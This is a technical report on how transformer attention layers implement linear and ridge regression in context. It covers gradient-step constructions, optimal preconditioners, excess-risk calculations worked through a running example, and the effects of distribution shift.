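# How transformers perform linear regression in context: constructions, depth, heads and statistical error

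## The regression task, its error measures and the attention layer

In-context learning is the use of examples in a model's input to perform a task that is new to the model. The transformer, the neural network architecture behind large language models, can do this with language. Given a few French words and their English translations, it translates the next French word without any change to its weights. This ability is hard to study with language because nobody can write down the distribution of text or the best possible answer. Linear regression, which fits a linear function to numerical data, avoids both problems. Statisticians have exact formulas for the error of its standard methods, and a transformer can take vectors of numbers as input instead of words. Researchers have used linear regression as a test case since 2022, and part of the resulting theory gives explicit weights that make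 a transformer run a regression algorithm on any data in its input.

### The prompt

A task is a regression problem with its own distribution of inputs x (vectors of d numbers) and labels y (single numbers). The prompt contains N labeled examples from that distribution and a query input x_q, whose label the model must predict. In a linear task, y = ⟨w*, x⟩ + ε, where ⟨w*, x⟩ is the inner product of the input with a weight vector w*, and ε is noise with mean zero and variance σ². Each prompt comes from a new task with a new w*, while the transformer's weights stay fixed.

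Most of the theory stacks the prompt as a matrix with one column per example:

```
x₁   x₂   …   x_N   x_q
y₁   y₂   …   y_N   0
```

The zero fills the place of the missing label, and after the last layer that position holds the prediction. Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers as Statisticians*, add rows underneath: zeros for working space, a constant 1, and an indicator that is 1 for examples and 0 for the query. Experiments with language-model architectures usually give each x and each y its own column, pad the labels with zeros to length d, and have the model predict after every input, so one prompt tests it with every number of examples up to N.

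### Fitting a line and measuring the error

Ridge regression chooses the weight vector w that minimises

(1/2N) Σᵢ (⟨w, xᵢ⟩ − yᵢ)² + (λ/2)‖w‖².

Least squares is the case λ = 0. If X is the N × d matrix with the inputs as rows and y the vector of labels, the solution is (XᵀX/N + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy/N. With fewer examples than dimensions and λ = 0 this inverse does not exist, infinitely many vectors fit the examples equally well, and the convention is to take the shortest. (Some papers leave out the division by N, which makes their λ larger by a factor of N.)

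The matrix XᵀX/N is the sample covariance of the inputs, an estimate of the true covariance Σ = E[xxᵀ]. The condition number κ is the largest eigenvalue of the covariance divided by the smallest, with λ added to both for ridge regression. A large κ means the inputs vary far more in some directions than in others, which slows iterative algorithms. Gradient descent needs on the order of κ log(1/ε) steps to come within ε of the solution, as Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023) recall in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*. Most of the constructions use one layer per step, so their depth also depends on κ.

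The risk of a vector w measures how well it predicts new data, rather than how well it fits the examples, and is the expected squared error on a fresh draw from the task, R(w) = E[(y − ⟨w, x⟩)²]. The best linear predictor is the vector with the lowest risk, Σ⁻¹E[yx]. It exists whether or not the task is linear, and in a linear task it is w*. Excess risk is the risk of a prediction minus the risk of the best linear predictor. For a linear prediction with weights ŵ it equals (ŵ − w*)ᵀΣ(ŵ − w*), which is the squared distance between the two vectors when Σ is the identity. The subtraction removes the error due to noise in the query's label, which no method can predict. A transformer's output need not be a linear function of the query, so its excess risk on a nonlinear task could in principle be negative.

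Excess risk is defined for a single task. When tasks come from a known prior, one can also average the error over tasks. The Bayes risk is the lowest average error that any method can reach.

### Why dσ²/N is the benchmark

The error of least squares on a linear task comes entirely from the noise in the examples. If Σ̂ is the sample covariance, the error in the weights is ŵ − w* = Σ̂⁻¹ · (1/N) Σᵢ εᵢxᵢ. Averaging over the noise with the inputs held fixed gives an excess risk of (σ²/N) · tr(ΣΣ̂⁻¹), where the trace tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. If Σ̂ equalled the true covariance Σ, the trace would be d and the excess risk would be dσ²/N, or σ²/N per estimated weight. On average, the mismatch between the two matrices can only raise this figure, because the trace of an inverse is convex.

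Mourtada (2019) proved in *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares* that no estimator has a lower worst-case excess risk over all possible w* than least squares, provided N ≥ d and an input has zero probability of falling on any given lower-dimensional plane. If either condition fails, the worst-case risk is infinite for every estimator, so a finite guarantee requires an assumption about w*. The proof of the first result gives w* a Gaussian prior, for which ridge regression is optimal, and then widens the prior until the penalty vanishes.

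For mean-zero Gaussian inputs with any covariance, the excess risk of least squares is exactly σ²d/(N − d − 1) when N > d + 1. Other input distributions can lower this risk only slightly. Mourtada rewrites the minimax risk as σ²E[ℓ/(1 − ℓ)], where ℓ is the leverage of one input among N + 1, the amount its fitted value changes when its label changes by one unit. Leverages average d/(N + 1), and ℓ/(1 − ℓ) is convex, so replacing ℓ with its average gives a lower bound of σ²d/(N − d + 1) for every input distribution.

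These expressions agree when N is much larger than d, and "excess risk of order dσ²/N" has become the standard that constructions must meet. This standard omits constants and often logarithmic factors. When N is only twice d, the exact Gaussian value is more than double dσ²/N, and a bound on the order of magnitude doesn't capture the difference.

### A running example

This report uses one set of numbers throughout. The inputs are standard Gaussian vectors in d = 20 dimensions, the noise variance is σ² = 0.25, and the true weights are independent Gaussians with variance 1/20, so the weight vector has an average squared length of 1. The prompt has N = 40 or N = 400 examples. A predictor that always outputs zero has an average excess risk of 1. The average excess risk of least squares is 5/19 ≈ 0.263 with 40 examples and 5/379 ≈ 0.013 with 400.

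Least squares makes no use of the prior on w*. For exactly this prior the Bayes predictor is ridge regression with λ = dσ²/N, as Bai and colleagues point out, which makes λ 0.125 or 0.0125 here. Its average error has a closed form in the limit where d and N grow in proportion. Dobriban and Wager (2015), in *High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Prediction*, derive it for noise of variance 1: with γ = d/N and a = average squared length of w* divided by σ², the expected squared error of optimally tuned ridge tends to

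½ [1 + ((γ − 1)/γ)a + √((1 − ((γ − 1)/γ)a)² + 4a)].

Here a = 4. Subtracting 1 for the noise and multiplying by 0.25 to return to the original units gives 0.175 for 40 examples and 0.0130 for 400. These are limiting values, but the theory was already accurate in 16 dimensions in Dobriban and Wager's simulations.

| Excess risk in the running example | N = 40 | N = 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Always predicting zero | 1 | 1 |
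| Least squares | 0.263 | 0.0132 |
| Minimax lower bound for any input distribution | 0.238 | 0.0131 |
| Ridge with λ = dσ²/N (Bayes, limiting formula) | 0.175 | 0.0130 |
| dσ²/N | 0.125 | 0.0125 |

The Bayes value can lie below the minimax bound because it is an average over the prior, whereas the bound concerns the worst w*. With 40 examples, knowing the prior removes a third of the excess risk of least squares. With 400, it removes less than two per cent, so it would be hard to tell from errors alone whether a model resembles least squares or the Bayes predictor.

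The condition number κ also depends on the sample size. The true covariance is the identity, with κ = 1, but an algorithm works with the sample covariance, whose eigenvalues lie roughly between (1 − √(d/N))² and (1 + √(d/N))² by the Marchenko–Pastur law. With 40 examples, this range is about 0.09 to 2.9, so κ is about 34, and the ridge penalty reduces it to about 14. With 400 examples, κ is about 2.5 with or without the penalty.

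### One attention layer

A transformer holds the prompt as a matrix with D rows, and D is the hidden width. In the barest format D is d + 1; Bai and colleagues allow a constant multiple of d. An attention layer updates every column by adding to it a weighted sum of transformed columns. Each of its M heads has three D × D matrices, Q, K and V (query, key and value), and works on column hᵢ as follows. It computes a score sᵢⱼ = ⟨Qhᵢ, Khⱼ⟩ for each column hⱼ, turns the scores into attention weights aᵢⱼ, and forms the sum Σⱼ aᵢⱼVhⱼ. The layer adds the sums from all its heads to hᵢ. (The attention literature uses "query" for the vector Qhᵢ of any column; "the query" on its own will always mean x_q.)

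The three types of attention differ only in how they get from scores to weights:

- linear attention: aᵢⱼ = sᵢⱼ/N
- ReLU attention: aᵢⱼ = max(sᵢⱼ, 0)/N
- softmax attention: aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ)/Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ)

Softmax attention is standard in language models, while linear and ReLU attention are easier to analyse. Suppose Q and K copy out the input part of a column, and V copies the label into the label row. Linear attention then replaces the query's zero with (1/N) Σⱼ yⱼ⟨xⱼ, x_q⟩, which is the prediction after one step of gradient descent from w = 0. This is an instance of the equivalence described in *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022). ReLU attention with the same matrices drops every example whose score is negative, but a second head with the signs of Q and V reversed restores them, since max(s, 0) − max(−s, 0) = s. Softmax attention returns a weighted average of the labels,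 with more weight on examples whose inputs have larger scores. Its weights are positive and sum to one at any prompt length. He, Pan and colleagues (2025) note in *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* that linear attention needs an explicit factor that depends on the number of examples, and that without the right one it generalises badly to prompts longer than those in training.

Papers also differ in which columns a head may use. The query column has a zero in place of a real label, so a head that treated it as an example would fit a false data point. *On the Role of Depth and Looping for In-Context Learning* (Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues, 2024) masks the query out of the sum. Bai and colleagues give the heads the indicator row, and He and colleagues let each column draw only on earlier ones. Gatmiry and colleagues also subtract the attention term where others add it, but the weights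 can absorb the change of sign.

A full transformer layer applies attention and then a small two-layer network, the MLP, which replaces each column h separately with h + W₂ max(W₁h, 0). Many of the regression constructions set W₁ and W₂ to zero and use attention alone. The depth L is the number of layers. Input-preserving attention, which Gatmiry and colleagues call restricted attention, computes its scores from the inputs alone and updates only the label row, so x₁, …, x_q stay the same in every layer. A looped transformer applies the same layer L times.

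The last measure of size is the parameter norm. The operator norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. For each layer, we add the largest operator norm among the Q and K matrices to the operator norms of all the V matrices (and of W₁ and W₂, if the layer has an MLP). The parameter norm is the maximum of this sum over layers. Without it, we would underestimate the size of a construction with few layers but enormous weights. Bai and colleagues' pretraining guarantees depend on the norm only through its logarithm.

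### The experiment that raised the question

Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, trained a GPT-2-style transformer from scratch on prompts of this kind, with 12 layers, 8 heads per layer and a width of 256. The inputs and weight vectors were standard Gaussian in d = 20 dimensions, and the labels had no noise. Training ran for 500,000 steps, each on 64 new prompts, with a squared-error loss on the predictions at every prompt length. On new weight vectors, the model followed least squares closely. Least squares reaches zero error once it has 20 examples. The transformer's squared error, divided by d, was 0.02 at that point and 0.0006 at 40 examples. The model cannot have done this by recalling training tasks, because even the best of the 32 million weight vectors seen in training would have left an error of about 0.2.

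The same model, trained without noise, also tracked least squares on noisy labels, including the rise in error when the number of examples is close to the dimension. Other changes made it less accurate: when Garg and colleagues tripled the inputs, for example, its error at 40 examples rose to 0.58, although the scale of the inputs does not affect least squares.

Later work has examined both weaknesses, the distance from zero error and the dependence on the training distribution. Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025), in *Transformers Don’t In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, kept d = 20 and 40 examples but trained on inputs from a 10-dimensional subspace. The model did well on inputs from that subspace but badly on inputs outside it. Garg and colleagues had trained on the full space and tested on a subspace, and had found little loss of accuracy. The two results are compatible, because a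 model can handle inputs less varied than its training data and still fail on more varied ones. Naim (2025), in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, reports the same sharp drop in performance in noiseless polynomial regression when the inputs or target functions shift.

Hill and colleagues also stress that, even inside the training distribution, the error of least squares on noiseless data is several orders of magnitude below the transformer's. How much this matters depends on the purpose. Liu, Grogan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models*, distinguish statistical least squares, judged against the best possible estimator given noise or too few examples, from numerical least squares, judged against the computer's rounding error. On noiseless problems with 5 unknowns and 20 equations,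 their trained transformers levelled off at a squared error of about 10⁻⁸ even with 64 layers, while gradient descent reached an error almost a million times smaller. The transformers' error is too large for numerical work, but it would be too small to notice in the running example, where noise alone leaves an excess risk of at least 0.013. The failures under a changed distribution are harder to dismiss, because true least squares would not have them.

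### Three separate questions

The claim that transformers perform linear regression in context can mean several things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

A construction shows what a transformer's weights can compute. It specifies Q, K and V for every head, with a proof that the resulting network computes, for example, ridge regression to within ε on every prompt that meets certain conditions. The proof does not involve training. The resources a construction uses are the number of layers and heads, the hidden width and the parameter norm.

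The evidence on what training finds is mostly experimental, with theorems for small models such as a single attention layer. Gradient-based training may not find a construction even when one exists. For example, Liu and colleagues found that architectures built only from polynomial operations, including linear attention, can express gradient descent almost to machine precision, but standard training only brought their error down to about 10⁻⁵. Trained models may also learn something other than the algorithm a theorist had in mind. Fu and colleagues find that their trained models resemble Newton's iteration more than gradient descent.

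Lower bounds describe limits that hold for any choice of weights, so they apply to both constructed and trained transformers. Some follow from the data alone, such as Mourtada's bound, which applies to any procedure that sees N noisy examples, including a transformer of unlimited size. Others depend on the architecture. Liu and colleagues prove that one layer of single-head softmax attention cannot square its entries exactly for all inputs, but their result doesn't establish how well it can approximate the square. Gatmiry and colleagues prove that a transformer with linear or ReLU attention makes a large error on some task, whatever its weights, if it has too few layers for the range of condition numbers it has to handle.

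## One linear attention layer as one gradient step

The linear attention layer described above predicts with the weight vector g = (1/N) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ, the result of one gradient step from w = 0. A step of size η gives the weight vector ηg and the prediction ⟨ηg, x_q⟩.

Suppose the inputs are single numbers and the prompt holds the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4). Then g = 5, and with η = 0.2 the prediction for x_q = 3 is 3, half the correct value of 6. A step size of 0.4 would have given exactly 6, because the sample covariance is 2.5 and 1/2.5 = 0.4. But η is one of the layer's weights, so it can't adjust to the sample covariance, which changes from prompt to prompt.

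### The weights, multiplied out

*Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* gives explicit weights for a step from any starting vector w₀. With each column holding an input and its label, they are

```
Q = K = | I  0 |        V = η · | 0     0 |
        | 0  0 |                | w₀ᵀ  −1 |
```

Q and K erase the labels, so the score between the query column and example i is ⟨xᵢ, x_q⟩. V turns column i into zeros with η(⟨w₀, xᵢ⟩ − yᵢ) in the label row, which is η times the error of w₀ on that example. Linear attention multiplies the two, sums over the examples and divides by N, and so adds

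(η/N) Σᵢ (⟨w₀, xᵢ⟩ − yᵢ)⟨xᵢ, x_q⟩

to the query's label slot. The gradient of the loss at w₀ is (1/N) Σᵢ (⟨w₀, xᵢ⟩ − yᵢ)xᵢ, and a gradient step subtracts η times this vector from w₀. The added amount is therefore the change that the step makes to the prediction for x_q, with the sign reversed. If w₀ = 0, the slot starts at 0 and ends at −η⟨g, x_q⟩, and a final multiplication by −1 gives the prediction.

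In the other columns, the reversed sign is useful because it turns each label yⱼ into a residual, yⱼ minus the change in the prediction for example j. A second layer can then take another gradient step on these residuals. With a single layer, the reversed sign is just an inconvenience, which Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023) avoid in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* by putting η instead of −η in the corner of V.

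If w₀ is nonzero, the query's label slot has to start at −⟨w₀, x_q⟩, but the standard prompt has a zero there. An attention layer alone cannot fill in this value exactly, which is a problem when tasks have something in common.

The construction uses one layer, one head and the minimum width of d + 1, without an MLP. When w₀ = 0, its parameter norm is 1 + η.

*Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* also compares these weights with trained ones. The experiment used noiseless tasks with d = N = 10 and inputs uniform between −1 and 1, and the constructed layer used the best η from a search over 10,000 tasks. On new tasks, the trained layer had the same loss and made almost the same predictions. Different algorithms can have equal losses, so the paper also compared the matrices directly. Multiplying KᵀQ by a constant and dividing V by the same constant leaves the output unchanged,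 and once this scaling was corrected for, the trained matrices looked like the constructed ones. A layer with the average of the two sets of weights also had the same loss. When the test inputs came from a wider range than in training, the losses of the trained and constructed layers rose quickly and by the same amount.

### The best weights for one layer

In mid-2023 three groups proved results that explain this agreement. Mahankali and colleagues studied a one-head linear attention layer with standard Gaussian inputs and task weights, and noisy labels. They showed that any setting of the layer with the lowest possible expected squared error computes one gradient step from zero.

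The proof uses two symmetries. Whatever its weights, the layer predicts ⟨ŵ, x_q⟩ for a vector ŵ that depends on the examples only through the sums Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ, Σ yᵢxᵢ and Σ yᵢ². The expected loss equals a constant plus the average squared distance between ŵ and the ridge solution, which is the Bayes predictor here. The layer can't reproduce the ridge solution, because that requires inverting a matrix that differs from prompt to prompt. Reversing the sign of every label gives an equally likely prompt. It also reverses the signs of the ridge solution and Σ yᵢxᵢ, but leaves the other two sums unchanged. Any contribution from those two sums alone is therefore uncorrelated with the ridge solution and only adds error. That leaves ŵ = B Σ yᵢxᵢ for some matrix B. Since standard Gaussian data have the same distribution after any rotation, the best B is the identity multiplied by a scalar, which is the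 step size.

This argument doesn't require the task to be linear. Mahankali and colleagues extend the theorem to nonlinear functions y = f(x) + ε, provided that f and −f are equally likely and that rotating the inputs leaves the distribution of f unchanged. A neural network with random Gaussian weights in its first and last layers meets both conditions. The best layer still takes one gradient step on the linear least-squares loss, though possibly with a different step size. It may predict such functions poorly, since its predictions are linear.

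When the inputs vary more in some directions than in others, one step size no longer suits all of them. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, worked out the optimum for Gaussian inputs with covariance Σ and noiseless labels. It is a preconditioned gradient step: the layer predicts ⟨Ag, x_q⟩, where the input block of KᵀQ holds a fixed matrix A. Wu, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *How Many Pretraining Tasks Are Needed for In-Context Learning of Linear Regression?*, added label noise. If each task weight has mean zero and variance ψ², the best preconditioner is

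A = [ (1 + 1/N) Σ + ((tr Σ + σ²/ψ²)/N) I ]⁻¹.

Neither of these results guarantees that training will find A. The loss isn't convex, because the output depends on the product of V and KᵀQ. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (Zhang, Frei and Bartlett, 2023) proves convergence for one kind of initialisation. It analyses gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, on the expected loss over an unlimited supply of tasks. Initially the only non-zero weights are the corner entry of V and a positive semidefinite matrix in the input block of KᵀQ, and both are small. The other relevant entries stay at zero throughout training, and the layer converges to a global minimum with the noiseless version of A. The paper leaves open whether training also converges from other initialisations.

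| | Inputs | Task weights | Label noise | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahankali and colleagues | standard Gaussian | standard Gaussian | yes | every global minimum is a plain gradient step |
| Ahn and colleagues | Gaussian, covariance Σ | standard Gaussian | no | a preconditioned step is a global minimum |
| Zhang, Frei and Bartlett | Gaussian, covariance Σ | standard Gaussian | no | training reaches this minimum |
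| Wu and colleagues | Gaussian, covariance Σ | Gaussian, variance ψ² | yes | the best preconditioner among one-step predictors |

### How the preconditioner depends on N

With very long prompts, A approaches Σ⁻¹ and the sample covariance is close to Σ, so Ag is close to the least-squares solution. Wu and colleagues describe the layer in this case as taking a Newton step. With shorter prompts, the multiple of the identity inside the bracket matters more. Like a ridge penalty, it keeps A from magnifying the directions in which the inputs barely vary.

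In a variant of the running example, ten of the twenty directions have variance 1.9 and the other ten have variance 0.1. The inverse covariance would multiply the low-variance components of g by 10 and the high-variance components by 0.53, a ratio of 19. The best layer for 40 examples multiplies them by 1.37 and 0.39, a ratio of 3.5. For 400 examples, the factors are 6.1 and 0.51.

The penalty doesn't disappear when the labels are noiseless, because tr Σ/N remains. Ahn and colleagues interpret it as an adjustment for the variance caused by too little data. Its form also depends on the prior over tasks. Mahankali and colleagues give the task weights the covariance Σ⁻¹, so that every direction contributes equally to the labels. The best preconditioner is then a scalar multiple of Σ⁻¹ at every prompt length.

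### The error of a single step

For standard Gaussian inputs the error takes only a few lines to derive. Write the labels as yᵢ = ⟨w*, xᵢ⟩ + εᵢ, so that

g = Σ̂w* + (1/N) Σᵢ εᵢxᵢ.

Averaged over prompts, g equals w*. Its squared length is larger than that of w*, for two reasons. The average of Σ̂² is (1 + (d + 1)/N) I, a standard fact about Gaussian vectors, and the noise term has an average squared length of dσ²/N. If w* has an average squared length of 1, as in the running example, then

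E‖g‖² = 1 + (d + 1)/N + dσ²/N.

Call this number c. Because the inputs have identity covariance, the excess risk is the average squared distance between ηg and w*, which is 1 − 2η + cη². It is smallest at

η = 1/c = 1/(1 + (d + 1)/N + dσ²/N),

and the minimum is 1 − η. This agrees with the formula for A when Σ = I and ψ² = 1/d. In the running example the excess risk simplifies to 26/(N + 26).

| Excess risk in the running example | N = 40 | N = 400 |
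|---|---|---|
| Best single gradient step | 0.394 | 0.061 |
| Least squares | 0.263 | 0.0132 |
| Ridge with λ = dσ²/N (Bayes, limiting formula) | 0.175 | 0.0130 |

The single step does worse relative to least squares as the prompt grows. With 400 examples, its excess risk is more than four times that of least squares, and it would need about 1,945 examples to match least squares with 400. Only when examples are scarce (between 22 and 32) does the single step beat least squares, whose error is very large when N is close to d.

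For large N, both errors fall like d/N, but with different coefficients. For least squares, the coefficient is the noise variance σ². For the single step, it is σ² plus roughly the squared length of w*, so the error grows with the signal as well as the noise. This is because g is Σ̂w* rather than w* even without noise, and the difference is proportional to w*. Least squares removes this difference by multiplying g by Σ̂⁻¹, which it computes anew for every prompt, while the attention layer can only multiply g by its fixed η.

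When the labels have no noise, least squares recovers w* exactly from 40 examples, while the best single gradient step still has an excess risk of 21/61, or about 0.34. Removing the noise from the running example would therefore lower the layer's excess risk by only about an eighth.

Wu and colleagues still describe the layer as nearly Bayes optimal. This is compatible with these numbers because "nearly" allows a constant factor, and the description applies when the signal is at most a constant multiple of the noise. In the running example, the signal variance is four times the noise variance, and the factor approaches 5.2 as N grows. If the variances were equal, it would be about 2. Without noise, no constant factor is enough, so a single layer cannot account for the near-zero errors that Garg and colleagues found in their 12-layer model.

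The best step size also depends on the prompt length in training, and the layer's step size is fixed after training. If the layer is then tested on a different prompt length, the same calculation gives an excess risk of (1 − η)² + 26η²/N, where N is now the test length and η is determined by the training length.

| Excess risk | 40 test examples | 400 test examples | Unlimited test examples |
|---|---|---|---|
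| Trained with 40 examples | 0.394 | 0.179 | 0.155 |
| Trained with 400 examples | 0.577 | 0.061 | 0.004 |

A layer trained on prompts of 40 examples has η = 0.61, so it outputs about 61 per cent of the correct answer, however many examples it later receives. A layer trained on prompts of 400 examples takes larger steps, which pass on more of the sampling error in a short prompt. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett prove a general version for Gaussian inputs with the same covariance as in training. Their formula covers labels of any kind, including nonlinear functions of the input, and measures the error against the best linear predictor. For a fixed dimension and covariance, the excess risk is at most of order 1/N_test + 1/N_train², and it disappears only if both prompt lengths grow.

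All these figures assume that Q and K have full rank. In practice, each head's rank is often lower than the model's width. *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?* (2026) derives the optimum for linear attention under a rank limit, in a simplified model where the prompt amounts to a noisy observation of the task weights. The best layer of rank r keeps the r directions in which the task weights vary most, shrinks them according to the noise, and ignores the rest. In the running example all directions matter equally, so a head of rank 10 would miss half the signal. Its excess risk would be 0.70 with 40 examples and would never fall below 0.5, however many examples were added.

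*Self-Attention as a Covariance Readout* (2026) proves that, as the prompt grows longer, the output of a single softmax head converges to the prediction of one gradient step on the population loss, up to a scale factor that can vary with the query. *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (2025) similarly compares training a softmax layer on finite prompts with training a linear layer on infinitely long ones. With finite prompts, softmax and linear attention behave differently enough to need separate treatment.

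### Why a new covariance defeats the layer

A wrong step size costs some accuracy, but a change in the input covariance can make the predictions useless. Suppose a layer has trained on long prompts with covariance Σ, so that A ≈ Σ⁻¹, and then receives a task whose inputs have covariance Σ_new. As the number of examples grows, g converges to Σ_new w*, and the prediction converges to

⟨Σ⁻¹Σ_new w*, x_q⟩.

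This prediction is correct for every w* and x_q only if Σ_new = Σ. More examples don't help, because the formula already assumes unlimited data. If the two matrices have the same eigenvectors, the layer multiplies the component of w* along each eigenvector by the ratio of the new variance to the old variance in that direction.

The simplest case is a change of units. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett point out that multiplying all inputs by c multiplies the covariance by c², which makes the layer's prediction c² times too large. With tripled inputs, the layer predicts nine times the correct value, and its squared error is 64 times that of always predicting zero. Zhang et al. connect this with the drop in accuracy that Garg et al. saw in a much larger model after tripling the inputs.

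Other changes do far less harm. With enough examples, the layer still predicts well when the task vector w* is unlike any in training or when label noise is added. A query from a different distribution is also harmless in long prompts, because Σ⁻¹Σ̂w* is close to w* whatever x_q is. It may do harm in a short noiseless prompt. For example, the layer predicts zero if the inputs have identity covariance and the query is orthogonal to every example.

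Training on many covariances does not remove the weakness. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett analyze training with random diagonal covariance matrices whose entries are independent exponential variables with mean 1. They prove that training still converges to a global minimum. In the limit of long prompts, the best preconditioner is the average of λ² divided by the average of λ³, where λ is the variance in one direction. For the exponential distribution, this is 2/6 = 1/3. The layer therefore multiplies each component of w* by λ/3, which is correct only where λ is 3, and on average it predicts a third of the correct value.

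From this we can also work out the cost. With unlimited examples, the average excess risk is that of predicting zero multiplied by

1 − E[λ²]²/(E[λ]E[λ³]) = 1 − 4/6 = 1/3.

A third of the possible error therefore remains even with the best possible training, unlimited data, and tasks from the training distribution. This is because correcting for a prompt's covariance requires applying an inverse that depends on that prompt, while a single linear attention layer can apply only a fixed matrix.

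Larger models can do better than a single linear attention layer. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett trained GPT-2-style transformers on 20-dimensional tasks, some with the identity covariance in every prompt and others with random covariances. The models trained on the identity also handled random covariances, as long as the variances weren't too large, but failed when the random covariances were multiplied by 4 or 9. Training on random covariances improved these results, though at a factor of 9 the models were still less accurate than least squares. Their error also rose sharply when prompts were longer than those in training. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett suspect the position encodings, the learned vectors that mark each place in the prompt, because training never updates the vectors for places beyond the training length.

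### Starting from a point other than zero

So far the task weights have had mean zero, which makes zero a sensible starting point. Real tasks often have something in common, so w* may instead vary around a nonzero mean β*. A good method would then start from β* and use the examples to estimate only the difference, w* − β*. *In-Context Learning of a Linear Transformer Block* (Zhang, Wu and Bartlett, 2024) shows that a linear attention layer can do this if a linear MLP follows it. The MLP has no ReLU or skip connection, so it just multiplies each column by a matrix, and a single hidden unit is enough.

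Let V be −I on the input rows and 1 on the label row, and let the input block of KᵀQ hold a symmetric preconditioner A. The attention layer then turns the query column into

- input rows: x_q − (1/N) Σᵢ xᵢ⟨xᵢ, Ax_q⟩
- label row: (1/N) Σᵢ yᵢ⟨xᵢ, Ax_q⟩

The MLP takes the inner product of the input rows with a stored vector β and adds the label row. The result is

⟨β, x_q⟩ + (1/N) Σᵢ (yᵢ − ⟨β, xᵢ⟩)⟨xᵢ, Ax_q⟩,

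which is the prediction after one preconditioned gradient step from β. The MLP supplies the term ⟨β, x_q⟩ that was missing from the query's label slot in the original construction. In exchange, the attention layer overwrites the query's input, so it is not input-preserving.

Zhang, Wu and Bartlett prove that no other weights for this block do better. The optimum has β = β*, and if the task weights vary independently with variance ψ², A is the same matrix as before. The excess risk at the optimum doesn't depend on β*, so adding a common mean to the running example would leave it at 0.394 and 0.061. The Bayes predictor changes in the same way, from ordinary ridge regression to ridge regression that penalises the distance from β* rather than from zero. When β* = 0, attention reaches the optimum without the MLP, so the theorem confirms the formula of Wu and colleagues for noisy labels without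 their restriction to one-step predictors.

Attention alone cannot reach this optimum when β* ≠ 0. A non-zero mean breaks the symmetry between a set of labels and its negative, so terms that were useless before can now help. In particular, the value matrix can store β*. But everything the layer adds to the query's label slot passes through a sum over the examples, so the stored mean arrives multiplied by a random quantity such as the sample covariance. Zhang, Wu and Bartlett prove that, for any weights, the excess risk of attention alone is higher than that of the full block by at least

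2⟨β*, Σβ*⟩ / (3(N + 1)).

The gap shrinks as the prompt grows but increases with the squared length of the mean. Suppose the tasks in the running example share a mean of squared length 10 and the prompt has 400 examples. The block then has an excess risk of 0.061, while the bound for attention alone is at least 0.078. The best preconditioned step from zero achieves 0.40, by a calculation like the one above, so the lowest excess risk for attention alone lies between 0.078 and 0.40.

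The same paper tests the idea on GPT-2-style models with 6 layers and 4 heads, using noiseless tasks with d = 20 and N = 40. When every coordinate of the mean was 10, the loss was 0.013 with MLPs and 8.871 without them. When the mean was zero, the loss was 0.003 with MLPs and 0.024 without them. The theorem doesn't cover these models, because they have several layers and use softmax, but it would lead us to expect the large gap at the non-zero mean. The eightfold difference at mean zero suggests that the MLPs in these models do more than store a starting point.

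Whether training finds the starting point is only partly settled. Zhang, Wu and Bartlett prove that gradient flow converges to β* and the best A when it acts directly on β and A. They note that their proof doesn't extend to training the weight matrices in the actual block, where β and A are spread over products of several matrices.

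## Gradient descent on the ridge loss with three heads per layer

A deeper transformer can adapt to a prompt's covariance, which a single linear attention layer cannot, by taking one gradient step per layer. The gradient of the ridge loss is (Σ̂ + λI)w − g, where Σ̂ is the sample covariance and g = (1/N) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ as before. Starting from w = 0, T steps of size η lead to

w_T = η(I + C + C² + … + C^(T−1)) g, where C = I − η(Σ̂ + λI).

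The bracket is a geometric series. If all eigenvalues of C lie strictly between −1 and 1, w_T approaches (Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹g, which is the ridge solution. The transformer's weights fix η and λ, and the layers build up the inverse from the prompt's covariance.

Bai and colleagues turn this into explicit weights for ReLU attention, with a bound on the error for every prompt that meets certain conditions.

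### A copy of the estimate in every column

The gradient-step construction in the previous section keeps the residuals in the label row and never writes down w itself. Bai and colleagues store w explicitly, and every column carries the same copy. Column i is

(xᵢ, yᵢ, w, 0, …, 0, 1, tᵢ),

where tᵢ is the indicator, 1 for an example and 0 for the query. At the start w = 0. The hidden width must be at least 2d + 3, which is 43 in the running example.

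When w is stored, the score is the residual and the value carries the input, whereas in the earlier construction the score compared two inputs and the value carried a residual. The input rows never change, but the attention is not input-preserving in the strict sense because the scores depend on w and the labels.

### The three heads

The residual of example j is rⱼ = ⟨w, xⱼ⟩ − yⱼ. A gradient step on the ridge loss changes w by −(η/N) Σⱼ rⱼxⱼ − ηλw. The first two heads compute the sum, and the third computes the shrinkage term −ηλw.

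| Head | Query vector Qhᵢ | Key vector Khⱼ | Value Vhⱼ, added to the rows of w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (w/2, −1/2, −2) | (xⱼ, yⱼ, R(1 − tⱼ)) | −2η′xⱼ |
| 2 | (−w/2, 1/2, −2) | (xⱼ, yⱼ, R(1 − tⱼ)) | 2η′xⱼ |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | −ηλw |

The remaining entries of each vector are zero. Bai and colleagues divide attention sums by the number of columns, N + 1, rather than by N, and setting η′ = η(N + 1)/N corrects for this.

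For an example, 1 − tⱼ is zero, so the scores of the first two heads are rⱼ/2 and −rⱼ/2. Since s = ReLU(s) − ReLU(−s), as before, the two heads together add

−2η′xⱼ [ReLU(rⱼ/2) − ReLU(−rⱼ/2)] = −η′rⱼxⱼ.

Summing over the examples and dividing by N + 1 gives −(η/N) Σⱼ rⱼxⱼ exactly.

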